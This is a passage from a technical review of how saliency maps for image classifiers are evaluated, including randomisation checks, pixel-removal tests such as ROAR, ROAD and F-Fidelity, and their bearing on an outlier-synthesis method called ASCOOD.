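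Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should behave differently from an untrained one. For one task, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. For another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to recognise the added shape. They also put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one of two groups of classes. In the tasks with two objects, guided backpropagation and raw gradients highlighted the relevant one, and their maps looked clearly different from those of untrained networks.

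The evidence consists mainly of example maps, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. Chaszczewicz writes that failing the test may reflect a strong built-in tendency of the network on a particular task rather than a general insensitivity to the weights. This gives little reason to trust guided backpropagation on ordinary photographs. Yona and Greenfeld's networks had learned to ignore one of the objects altogether, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues found nearly identical maps when they computed them for a cat and a dog in the same picture using a single network.

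In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) give a different reason why maps may persist. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to a pixel, no layer above them can, whatever its weights are. Binder and colleagues randomised the upper part of the network VGG-16 five times, with different random weights each time. Maps from layer-wise relevance propagation still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish, and still ignored the surface of a lake.

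Large activations also tend to keep their influence when weights are random. Suppose one unit has an activation of 5 and another has 1, and both get independent random weights from the same normal distribution around zero. The smaller activation then makes the larger contribution in absolute value only about one time in eight. Binder and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for groups of activations.

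Networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input forward unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with their original values, so a faithful map should not have changed much either.

### Why a map may change

Noise has the opposite effect and makes a method look sensitive to the weights. The part of SSIM that compares the structure of two patches, A and B, is

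(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Suppose a method gives exactly the same pattern before and after randomisation, with a variance of 1. The expression is then 1, and the method fails. Now add independent noise with a variance of 4 to each map. Each variance rises to 5 while the covariance stays at 1, so the expression falls to about 2/10, or 0.2. The method now appears to depend on the weights, although the informative part of its map has not changed at all.

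A method that ignores both the image and the network and returns random numbers would get close to the best possible score. Binder and colleagues prove this for SSIM, and the noise comparison by Adebayo and colleagues suggests the same for the other measures. This flaw favors the raw gradient, because gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise. Binder and colleagues also test maps by blurring the highest-scoring regions and measuring how far the predicted probability falls. Guided backpropagation, which produces much cleaner maps, does better than the raw gradient on this test, though blurring has its own problems.

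Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, show that a small change can make a failing method pass these checks. They compute gradient times input for every class and compare the scores at each pixel. A pixel keeps a positive score for the predicted class only if no other class gives it a higher one, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. All other pixels are set to zero.

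In a network with random weights, if the predicted class's scores behave like independent random numbers among those of 1,000 classes, each score has a 1/1,000 chance of being the highest and the same chance of being the lowest. The competition would then keep only about 0.2% of the scores, leaving the map almost blank. In a trained network, the predicted class has a much larger logit than the others. Its scores add up to roughly that logit, so the competition keeps many more of them. Gupta and Arora judged the resulting maps to be about as good as ordinary gradient times input. With only two classes, as on Waterbirds, the competition would keep about 75% of the scores in a random network under the same assumptions.

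Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can show whether the weights affect a map, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. Adebayo and colleagues also present their tests as a way to rule methods out. For the raw gradient, a pass means only that the map depends on the network. The gradients in BlockMNIST also depended on the network but still highlighted the block with no digit.

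It remains unclear whether the noise in gradient maps reflects something the network has learned or a limitation of the method. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which maps the influence of individual pixels in training images, still treats the question as open. Randomising the weights cannot settle it, because the noise would change in either case.

### Shifting all the pixel values

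A map can also change when nothing relevant has changed. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel value and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate. If a unit computes w · x + b and every image shifts by m, the new constant is

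b′ = b − w · m

so that w · (x + m) + b′ = w · x + b. The two networks have the same weights and make the same prediction for every digit, with 98.3% accuracy. Their input gradients are also identical.

The shift did not change the maps from raw gradients and guided backpropagation, but it did change those from gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. The shift moves zero from black to white, so with gradient times input, white pixels now score zero and black pixels can get a nonzero score.

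Integrated gradients with a black baseline gave the same maps as before, because black moved from 0 to −1 along with the images. To make this baseline fail too, Kindermans and colleagues shifted the images by a picture of a checkered box instead of a single number. The box then appeared in the maps, although the predictions were still the same. This result is less damaging than it looks, because adding the same picture to the baseline leaves every difference x − x′ unchanged and restores the original map. The method's stability therefore depends on choosing a baseline that represents the same thing after the shift as before.

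SmoothGrad does not help with this problem. Kindermans and colleagues found that it is stable under a shift if the method it averages is stable, and unstable otherwise.

ASCOOD uses raw gradients, so subtracting the average colour from its training images doesn't change its maps, but rescaling the images does. If preprocessing divides the pixel values by 0.25, the gradient with respect to the rescaled values is a quarter of the original. A step of α times this gradient, converted back to the original pixel scale, is a sixteenth as large as it would be without rescaling. If the three colours have different scaling factors, the ranking of the gradient values can also change, which can change what ASCOOD selects to perturb.

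### Nearly identical images

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, found that two similar images with the same predicted class can get very different saliency maps. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the direction that changes the map fastest was nearly perpendicular to the direction that changes the prediction score fastest, so the map can change while the prediction stays the same.

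A function of two pixels is enough to produce the effect:

z = max(x₁, x₂)

At (0.50, 0.51) the output is 0.51 and the gradient is (0, 1). At (0.51, 0.50) the output is still 0.51, but the gradient is (1, 0). Changing each pixel by 0.01 moves all the saliency from one pixel to the other. Both gradients are correct. The output of a ReLU network changes continuously with the image, but its gradient can jump when a unit switches on or off.

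Averaging with SmoothGrad, using noise of standard deviation 0.1, gives scores of about (0.47, 0.53) at the first point and (0.53, 0.47) at the second, so the difference nearly disappears. However, the averaged scores are less accurate about very small changes to the image.

Ghorbani and colleagues compare this instability to adversarial examples, which do not make neural networks useless, and they do not conclude that saliency maps are meaningless. For ASCOOD, the effect depends on where the scores move. If a slightly different crop of a photograph shifts the largest gradients from a bird's head to its wings, the outlier still has a damaged bird, and the variation may even be useful. If they shift from the bird to the water, training on the result teaches the network the wrong lesson. Comparing the selected pixels with the outline of the bird over many small changes to the image would show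 which kind of shift is more common.

### Retraining the network

The random seed of a training run determines the initial weights and the order of the training images. Two networks trained with different seeds can reach the same accuracy but use different evidence, such as a bird's head in one and its wings in the other. Their saliency maps should then differ, and smoothing each map separately will not remove this difference.

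Averaging over several networks does reduce such differences. If network *m* has the logit z_m and the gradient G_m, then

(1/M) · (G_1 + … + G_M) = ∇[(1/M) · (z_1 + … + z_M)]

The average map is therefore the exact gradient of the average logit. Suppose that 20% of the variance in each map comes from a pattern that all the networks share, and the rest is independent across networks. Maps from two networks then have a correlation of 0.2. Two averages, each over ten different networks, have a correlation of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.08) = 0.71.

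The averaged map is better for finding which parts of a photograph tend to identify a bird, because it depends less on random variation in one training run. It is less suitable for finding a fault in a particular network, since averaging could hide a feature that only that network relies on. ASCOOD is closer to the first case, because it is meant to damage the bird itself rather than the features one network relies on. However, training ten networks at once would take about ten times as much computation.

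### Maps from a network still in training

ASCOOD computes its gradients with the network's current weights, so its first maps come from a network that has not finished learning. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training starts from random weights, as in the final stage of the randomisation test, where no learned weights remain. The raw gradient passes that test because its map for a random network is unlike its map for a trained one, so these first maps contain little of what the network will eventually learn. Any structure in them comes from the image and the architecture, as with the untrained edge detector.

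On Waterbirds, ASCOOD starts with features from ImageNet but needs a new final layer, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and Waterbirds has two. This resembles the first stage of the test, in which only the top layer is random. At that stage, Adebayo and colleagues found that signed scores quickly lost their original order. The signs of ASCOOD's first gradients are therefore unlikely to reflect anything learned about waterbirds and landbirds. Adding the gradient in a small step still raises the current network's logit, but training has not yet tied that logit to waterbirds.

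The sizes of the gradients may be more informative than their signs. Binder and colleagues argue that regions with large activations keep their influence when the layers above are random. If the pretrained features respond strongly to birds, the bird may therefore stand out before the final layer is trained. This argument applies less well to raw gradients, which are noisier than the maps Binder and colleagues studied and do not multiply the derivative by the activation. Even if the early maps select the wrong pixels, a large step at that stage could damage enough of the image to make a usable outlier.

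Training for many epochs gives ASCOOD some protection against unstable saliency maps. The weights and random crops change between epochs, so each photograph produces a new map each time. Random errors therefore damage different pixels in different epochs, and no part of the background becomes a consistent sign of an outlier. Training for many epochs does not protect against errors that recur in every epoch, such as a bias toward sharp edges.

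### Unfamiliar images

All these results concern images of classes the network was trained on. For an out-of-distribution (OOD) image, it isn't obvious where the map should be brightest. *GAIA* (2023) shows examples where the map for a familiar object is reasonable and the map for an OOD object looks meaningless, and it uses this difference to compute a score for detecting OOD images.

*GAIA* uses the derivatives of the logit with respect to feature maps inside the network rather than pixels. Many of these derivatives are exactly zero for familiar images, but far fewer are for OOD images, so the influence on the logit is spread over more features. The average derivative of each feature map is also more extreme for OOD images. The GAIA-Z version of the method scores an image by the share of derivatives that are not zero, and the GAIA-A version uses the averages.

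With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, GAIA-Z had an average FPR@95 of 3.26%, compared with 26.36% for the best of the nine other methods. On CIFAR-100, the averages were 29.10% and 74.51%. But with a different network trained on CIFAR-100, GAIA-Z accepted 87.06% of Tiny ImageNet images, compared with 76.94% for the method that uses the largest softmax probability. On ImageNet, GAIA-A did better than GAIA-Z, with an average of 37.42%, but a method that reshapes the network's activations reached 32.18%. *GAIA* also performs worse on vision transformers.

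Derivatives near the pixels separate familiar images from OOD ones much less well. On CIFAR-10, GAIA-Z had an FPR@95 of 57.15% when it used only the first of ResNet-34's four blocks of layers, compared with 6.42% when it used only the last. A pixel-level saliency map may therefore look much the same for familiar and OOD images, even when the derivatives deeper in the network clearly differ.

*Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) reports a related pattern, again using gradients with respect to features. The gradients of the predicted class point in consistent directions around a familiar image but conflict around an OOD image. The method sets the 5% of features with the largest gradients to zero, estimates the new logits to first order, and computes a detection score from them. The idea is that confidence in an OOD image often depends on a few features that happen to be large, while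 confidence in a familiar class depends on more of them. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the method had an average FPR@95 of 7.91%, against 13.92% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

The detection results support the method better than they support the explanation. In many of the experiments, Gu and colleagues alter the features of the penultimate layer. If only a linear layer follows, the gradient of a class's logit is that class's weights, so it is the same for every image with that prediction. The scattered directions in their plot of OOD images could then mean only that the network assigns these images to many different classes. Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. For one test with ResNet-50, the FPR@95 is 10.11% in the text but 11.11% in the table, where an earlier method does better, at 9.62%.

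If pixel gradients become less orderly as an image becomes less familiar, that would affect ASCOOD directly. A large step takes the image far from the training data, where its gradient may no longer match that of the original photograph. Computing the gradient at several points between the photograph and the outlier would show how soon it stops matching.

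## Testing saliency maps by removing pixels

A saliency map can depend on the network's weights and still highlight pixels that have little to do with the prediction. A more direct test is to remove the highlighted pixels and see whether the class score falls. But something must replace those pixels, and the replacement also affects the score. Researchers have tried retraining networks on the altered images and filling the gaps less conspicuously, but these changes have also altered which maps rank highest.

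### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the deletion and insertion tests in their usual form. The deletion test removes pixels a few at a time, starting with the most salient, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. The map's score is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed. A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

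Unlike a comparison with human outlines, these tests do not penalise a map for correctly showing that a network relies on the background.

A row of five pixels is enough to show the calculation. Suppose the class score is

z = 0.8x₁ + 0x₂ + 0.2x₃ + 0.3x₄ + 0.1x₅

and the image is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1), two mid-grey pixels followed by three white ones. The score is then 1. The gradient ranks the pixels 1, 4, 3, 5, 2. For comparison, a map that ignores the classifier and puts the white pixels first could rank them 4, 3, 5, 1, 2. Removing a pixel means turning it black.

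| Pixels removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, gradient | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Deletion, brightness | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Insertion, gradient | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, brightness | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |

Each step covers a fifth of the image, so the first area is (0.5 × 1 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.30. The gradient does better on both tests. For each map, the two areas add up to 1 because the score here is a sum of separate contributions from the pixels. When pixels interact, the tests can give different information. With min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), deleting the first pixel has no effect, but inserting it into (0, 0) raises the output from 0 to 1.

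*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets an area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the network completely stops recognizing the bird. This interpretation is exact only if the probability stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0. In the five-pixel example, the area is 0.30, but the score reaches zero only after four pixels are removed.

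Petsiuk and colleagues used the tests to evaluate their own method, also called RISE. It covers an image with thousands of random masks and scores each pixel by the average class probability when that pixel is visible. For the convolutional network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. The deletion result may slightly overstate how well RISE performs, because both the method and the test turn pixels black.

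### What to put in place of a pixel

A removed pixel can be filled with values other than black. The next table shows how much the score in the five-pixel example drops when each pixel is replaced individually. The blurred value is the average of the pixel and its immediate neighbours.

| Fill | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
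| Mid-grey | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Blurred | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

Pixel 1 matters most with a black fill, pixel 4 with grey and pixel 3 with blur. Pixel 1 is already mid-grey, so a grey fill doesn't change it. With grey, the deletion area is 0.83 for the gradient map and 0.77 for the brightness map, so the brightness map now beats the exact gradient even though it ignores the classifier. Each fill compares the image with a different baseline, and none of them is the correct one. The choice of baseline matters here as it does for integrated gradients.

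Petsiuk and colleagues chose a constant fill for deletion because a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred patch contained. They started insertion from a blurred image because a patch restored onto a plain canvas has sharp edges that can mislead the classifier, so that an oval patch, for example, might look like a balloon.

Real networks show the same dependence on the fill. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested several kinds of map on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Gradient times input ranked first when they replaced the most salient pixels with the dataset's average colour, but SHAP ranked first when they used random colours. One reason for such changes is that painting over an edge in a single colour leaves an edge with a different contrast, while random colours break it up.

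The main objection to removal tests is that the damaged image is unlike anything in the training data. The class probability may fall because the image is strange rather than because it has lost evidence for the class.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5%, while one trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. So the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information, and the first network lost about 63 of its 76 points because it had not been trained on such images.

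### ROAR

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). It computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from random weights on the modified images. The better the map, the lower the new network's accuracy should be. They trained five networks for each combination of method, dataset and share of pixels removed. As controls, they removed either random pixels or pixels chosen by an edge detector.

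The table gives test accuracy, in percent, on photographs of bird species (Birdsnap) and dishes (Food-101). Networks trained on the intact images reach 66.65% on Birdsnap and 84.54% on Food-101.

| How pixels were chosen | Birdsnap, 10% removed | Birdsnap, 90% removed | Food-101, 10% removed | Food-101, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60.11 | 38.12 | 80.66 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 59.73 | 44.33 | 81.17 | 69.58 |
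| Raw gradient | 62.12 | 56.08 | 83.79 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 64.79 | 60.30 | 84.01 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 58.47 | 59.76 | 80.06 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.44 | 65.02 | 83.97 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 42.88 | 12.40 | 79.29 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 41.71 | 9.23 | 79.55 | 15.69 |

Raw gradients and integrated gradients do worse than random choice throughout. Guided backpropagation does slightly better than random when 10% of the pixels are removed and much worse at 90%. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages 15 gradients here, does worse than a single gradient. When 90% of the pixels are removed in SmoothGrad's order, a new network can still identify the birds almost as well as from intact photographs.

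The sign of the scores probably explains part of this result. These rankings run from the most positive score to the most negative, so the last tenth of the pixels contains the largest negative gradients. If those pixels lie on the bird, ROAR leaves much of the bird in place. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring the scores, which ranks pixels by the size of their scores regardless of sign, makes all three basic methods slightly better than random.

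In this respect, ASCOOD's gradient addition resembles the squared version, while its shuffling is closer to the signed one.

The two methods that do far better than random also discard the sign, but they do so before averaging. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the gradients g over the noisy copies of an image, and VarGrad takes their variance. The two are related by

average of g² = (average of g)² + variance of g

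If a pixel's gradients in four copies are 3, −3, 2 and −2, its SmoothGrad score is 0, while its SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scores are both 6.5. Hooker and colleagues suggest that the average gradient is often small compared with the average square, which would explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad perform similarly. Removing the pixels that these two methods score highest tends to remove whole objects, while the pixels removed using the other methods are scattered over the image. The two methods' maps could help select pixels for ASCOOD to damage, but they don't show in which direction to change each pixel.

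### What retraining changes

ROAR can give an accurate saliency map a bad score, because it measures the accuracy of a new network while the map describes the original one. Suppose a Waterbirds network relies only on the background and its map correctly highlights the background. After ROAR removes the background, a new network can learn to recognise the birds instead, so its accuracy hardly drops and the map gets a bad score.

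Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ, but argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative. If accuracy does not fall, there is more than one possible explanation.

Their own demonstration of the need for retraining illustrates the difference. They generated data with 16 inputs, of the form

x_j = a_j · z/10 + d_j · η + ε/10

where the label depends on whether z is positive, η is shared noise, and ε is further noise. Only the first four values a_j are nonzero, so only four inputs contain the signal. The worst possible ranking puts the other twelve first. Removing inputs in that order quickly reduced the accuracy of the original model, but the retrained models lost no accuracy until all twelve had gone. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining was wrong about this ranking.

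But the twelve inputs are suppressor variables. If the original model used them to cancel the noise η in the informative inputs, removing them harmed its predictions. ROAR shows that the label can be predicted without them, which is a fact about the data rather than the original model.

Redundancy causes a related problem, since a new network trained on birds without heads can use the wings instead. This is partly why Hooker and colleagues remove several shares of the pixels. A sudden drop in accuracy at one of them would reveal a set of redundant features.

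ROAR also takes a lot of compute. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran it for eight methods at five levels with three repetitions, which takes 120 training runs, and doing this on ImageNet would have taken too much compute. On CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM was among the best methods and integrated gradients did badly.

### The shape of the gap

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a flaw that retraining introduces. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Given a good map, ROAR paints over the object in grey. The retrained network can then classify the image by the position of the grey patch, so its accuracy stays at 100% and the good map gets the worst possible score.

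Rong and colleagues express this in terms of mutual information. I(A; B) is the amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. If x′ is the damaged image, C the class and M the mask that marks the removed pixels, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side limits how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what ROAR is meant to measure. The second is the information about the class in the shape of the mask. The third would offset the second, but it is zero if the network can determine the mask from the image, which it nearly always can with a uniform fill.

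In practice, the masks leak a lot of information about an image's class. Rong and colleagues trained networks on the masks alone, without the images' pixel values. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for full images.

Their remedy, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), uses a simple form of inpainting to make the gaps harder to see. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, then adds a little noise. The four neighbours that share a side with the pixel each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. If the side neighbours have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 before the noise is added. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together.

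The new fill changed the ranking of the methods. The table lists integrated gradients (IG) and three averaged versions of it from best to worst on CIFAR-10, with retraining in every case.

| Fill | Most salient pixels removed first | Least salient pixels removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | IG, VarGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad, IG, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |
| Neighbours plus noise | SmoothGrad, IG, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad | SmoothGrad, IG, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |

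SmoothGrad ranks either best or worst of the four with a uniform fill, depending on which pixels are removed first. The neighbour fill gives the same ranking for both orders of removal. Across all eight methods that Rong and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between the two orders rose from −0.01 with the uniform fill to 0.61 with the neighbour fill.

This also undermines the advice to square the gradients before averaging, which one might draw from Hooker and colleagues' finding that SmoothGrad performed poorly and its squared version performed well. However, the datasets differ, and squaring still did well when Rong and colleagues combined it with guided backpropagation, so neither experiment settles which kind of averaging is best in general.

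ROAD also avoids retraining. With the neighbour fill, rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most salient pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least salient were. With a uniform fill, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.09. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 for ROAR.

### A bias towards blurry maps

Consistency between the two orders of removal does not prove that ROAD measures the right thing. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; workshop version 2026), Song, Cha and Seo blurred saliency maps before running the tests. The blur used neither the network nor the photograph, so it could not add information about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78.

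This is probably because solid patches destroy more information than scattered pixels. On CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, accuracy was 70.99% after removing a random half of the pixels and retraining, but 28.15% when the removed half was a random rectangle. Neither method uses a saliency map, yet the rectangle would score better than most saliency maps. Without any added blur, the smoothness of the masks accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

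Song and colleagues also give an example in which the ROAR score improves while the map loses all its information about the network. Each image has two independent pixels, and the label equals the first. The map ranks pixel 1 first for half of the networks and pixel 2 first for the other half, so removing the top pixel removes the information about the label only half the time. If the map instead ranks pixel 1 first for every network, the ROAR score improves because that information is always lost. But the map is then the same for every network, so it would fail the randomisation test completely.

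An improvement from blurring can be real. Raw gradients are noisy, and averaging neighbouring scores can make a ranking more accurate without adding information, much as averaging repeated measurements reduces error. The correlation with smoothness is also ambiguous, since a map that correctly picks out whole objects will be smooth too. But the random rectangles show that shape alone can have a large effect, and Song and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the maps' smoothness alongside their scores.

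### Fine-tuning once

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, try to avoid both strange images and leaks. They take the original network and train it a little further on images with random pixels missing, up to a share β of the image. Because the masks are random, they reveal nothing about the class, and one such network serves for every saliency method. The test then removes a random selection from the map's top s pixels, instead of all of them, and never more than the share β. Of those top pixels it removes the fraction

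min(α, βN/s)

where N is the number of pixels in the image and α is the fraction one would otherwise choose. With N = 1,000, s = 400, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, this is 0.25, so the test removes 100 pixels instead of 200.

To check the tests, Zheng and colleagues mixed noise into a saliency map at six levels, from 0 to 100%. More noise should make the map worse, so the correct order is known. They correlated that order with the one each test produced when it removed the most salient pixels. A correlation of −1 means the test put all six maps in the right order, and 1 means it reversed them.

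| Images and original map | Removing all top pixels | ROAR | Removing random subsets | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the versions of Grad-CAM in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order, with noisy maps above the clean one. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to leakage and problems with the retraining. A preference for smooth maps cannot explain it, since the clean map is the smoothest. F-Fidelity does best, but in three of the four rows, removing random subsets gets the order right without further training. That training makes a difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, where F-Fidelity still makes mistakes.

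This check is also easier than comparing different saliency methods, which is what people want the tests for. A test that can distinguish a map from a noisier copy of itself may not be able to show whether Grad-CAM is more accurate than integrated gradients. The check also assumes that the original map was good enough for noise to make it worse.

F-Fidelity can also estimate how many pixels matter. Suppose an object covers 200 pixels and the map ranks them first. Removing 100 of the top 200 pixels damages only the object, but removing 100 of the top 400 takes about half of them from the background, so the effect on accuracy is smaller. Zheng and colleagues prove a result of this kind for an idealised classifier and a correct ranking. In principle, the point where the effect peaks could help set ASCOOD's kept share, but only if the map already finds the object.

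### Do the tests agree?

Tomsett and colleagues found that different removal tests often favour different maps, so the tests can't all be measuring the same quality. They tested four saliency methods on a single network with 86% accuracy, using an edge detector as a control. Removing the most salient pixels first gave one ranking of the methods. Removing the least salient first reversed it, and the edge detector then ranked among the best. It gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and painting over those areas changes little.

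They also compared removal in sequence with faithfulness, which removes pixels individually and correlates the effect of each removal with the pixel's score. Across images, the correlation between faithfulness and the result of removing the most salient pixels in sequence was 0.34 for gradient maps and 0.00 for SHAP.

Results also varied from one image to the next. Tomsett and colleagues ranked the methods on each of the 10,000 test images and measured the agreement between the rankings with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for agreement no better than chance. People often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose rank was more consistent than those of the real methods. So the method that scores best on average may well not give the best map for a particular photograph. Tomsett and colleagues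 present this as proof that removal tests can be unreliable, but they don't claim that the tests always are.

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) addresses such inconsistencies with Meta-Rank, a benchmark that compares attribution methods across multiple settings. Its conclusions depend less on one arbitrary choice, but combining tests does not remove a bias they share, such as the one towards blurry maps.

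Unreliable tests matter more when saliency methods disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found that popular explanation methods often disagree, and that practitioners tend to resolve the conflict with ad hoc rules of thumb. One of their measures is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. In the five-pixel example, the gradient's top two pixels are 1 and 4 and the brightness map's are 4 and 3, so the agreement is 50%. A stricter measure also requires each shared feature to have the same rank, which gives zero agreement here because pixel 4 ranks second for the gradient and first for the brightness map.

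The raw gradient measures sensitivity and integrated gradients measures contribution, so the two methods can rank pixels differently and both be correct. In that case, a removal test shows which method's definition of importance is closer to the test's own, given the chosen fill for the removed pixels, rather than which map is more accurate.

### Removal tests and damaged training images

ASCOOD also selects pixels with a saliency map and damages them, but its good detection results do not amount to a successful removal test. A removal test works only if the image stays as ordinary as possible apart from the missing evidence, because any other oddity could account for the fall in the score. ASCOOD's images are meant to look strange, because they should belong to no class.

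A deletion test counts a map as good if damaging its top pixels lowers the class score, whereas ASCOOD's gradient addition is meant to ruin the object while keeping the score high. If gradient addition works as intended, a deletion test that used it as the fill would rate the map poorly.

ASCOOD's training loss also doesn't show whether the map highlighted the bird, because the classifier can lower the loss by recognising the pattern of the damage, just as a network in ROAR can learn from the shape of a grey patch. Good detection of unaltered images is stronger evidence, but ASCOOD can achieve that without a map, as it did on CIFAR-10.

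Regmi's comparison of shuffling selected pixels with shuffling random ones is closer to a removal test. Shuffling the selected pixels worked clearly better on Waterbirds, although they came from a ranking similar to the signed gradients that did worse than random in ROAR. The two results are compatible because a map scores poorly in ROAR if a new network can still identify the bird from the remaining pixels, while ASCOOD may only need to damage the bird enough to stop the classifier from relying on the lake.
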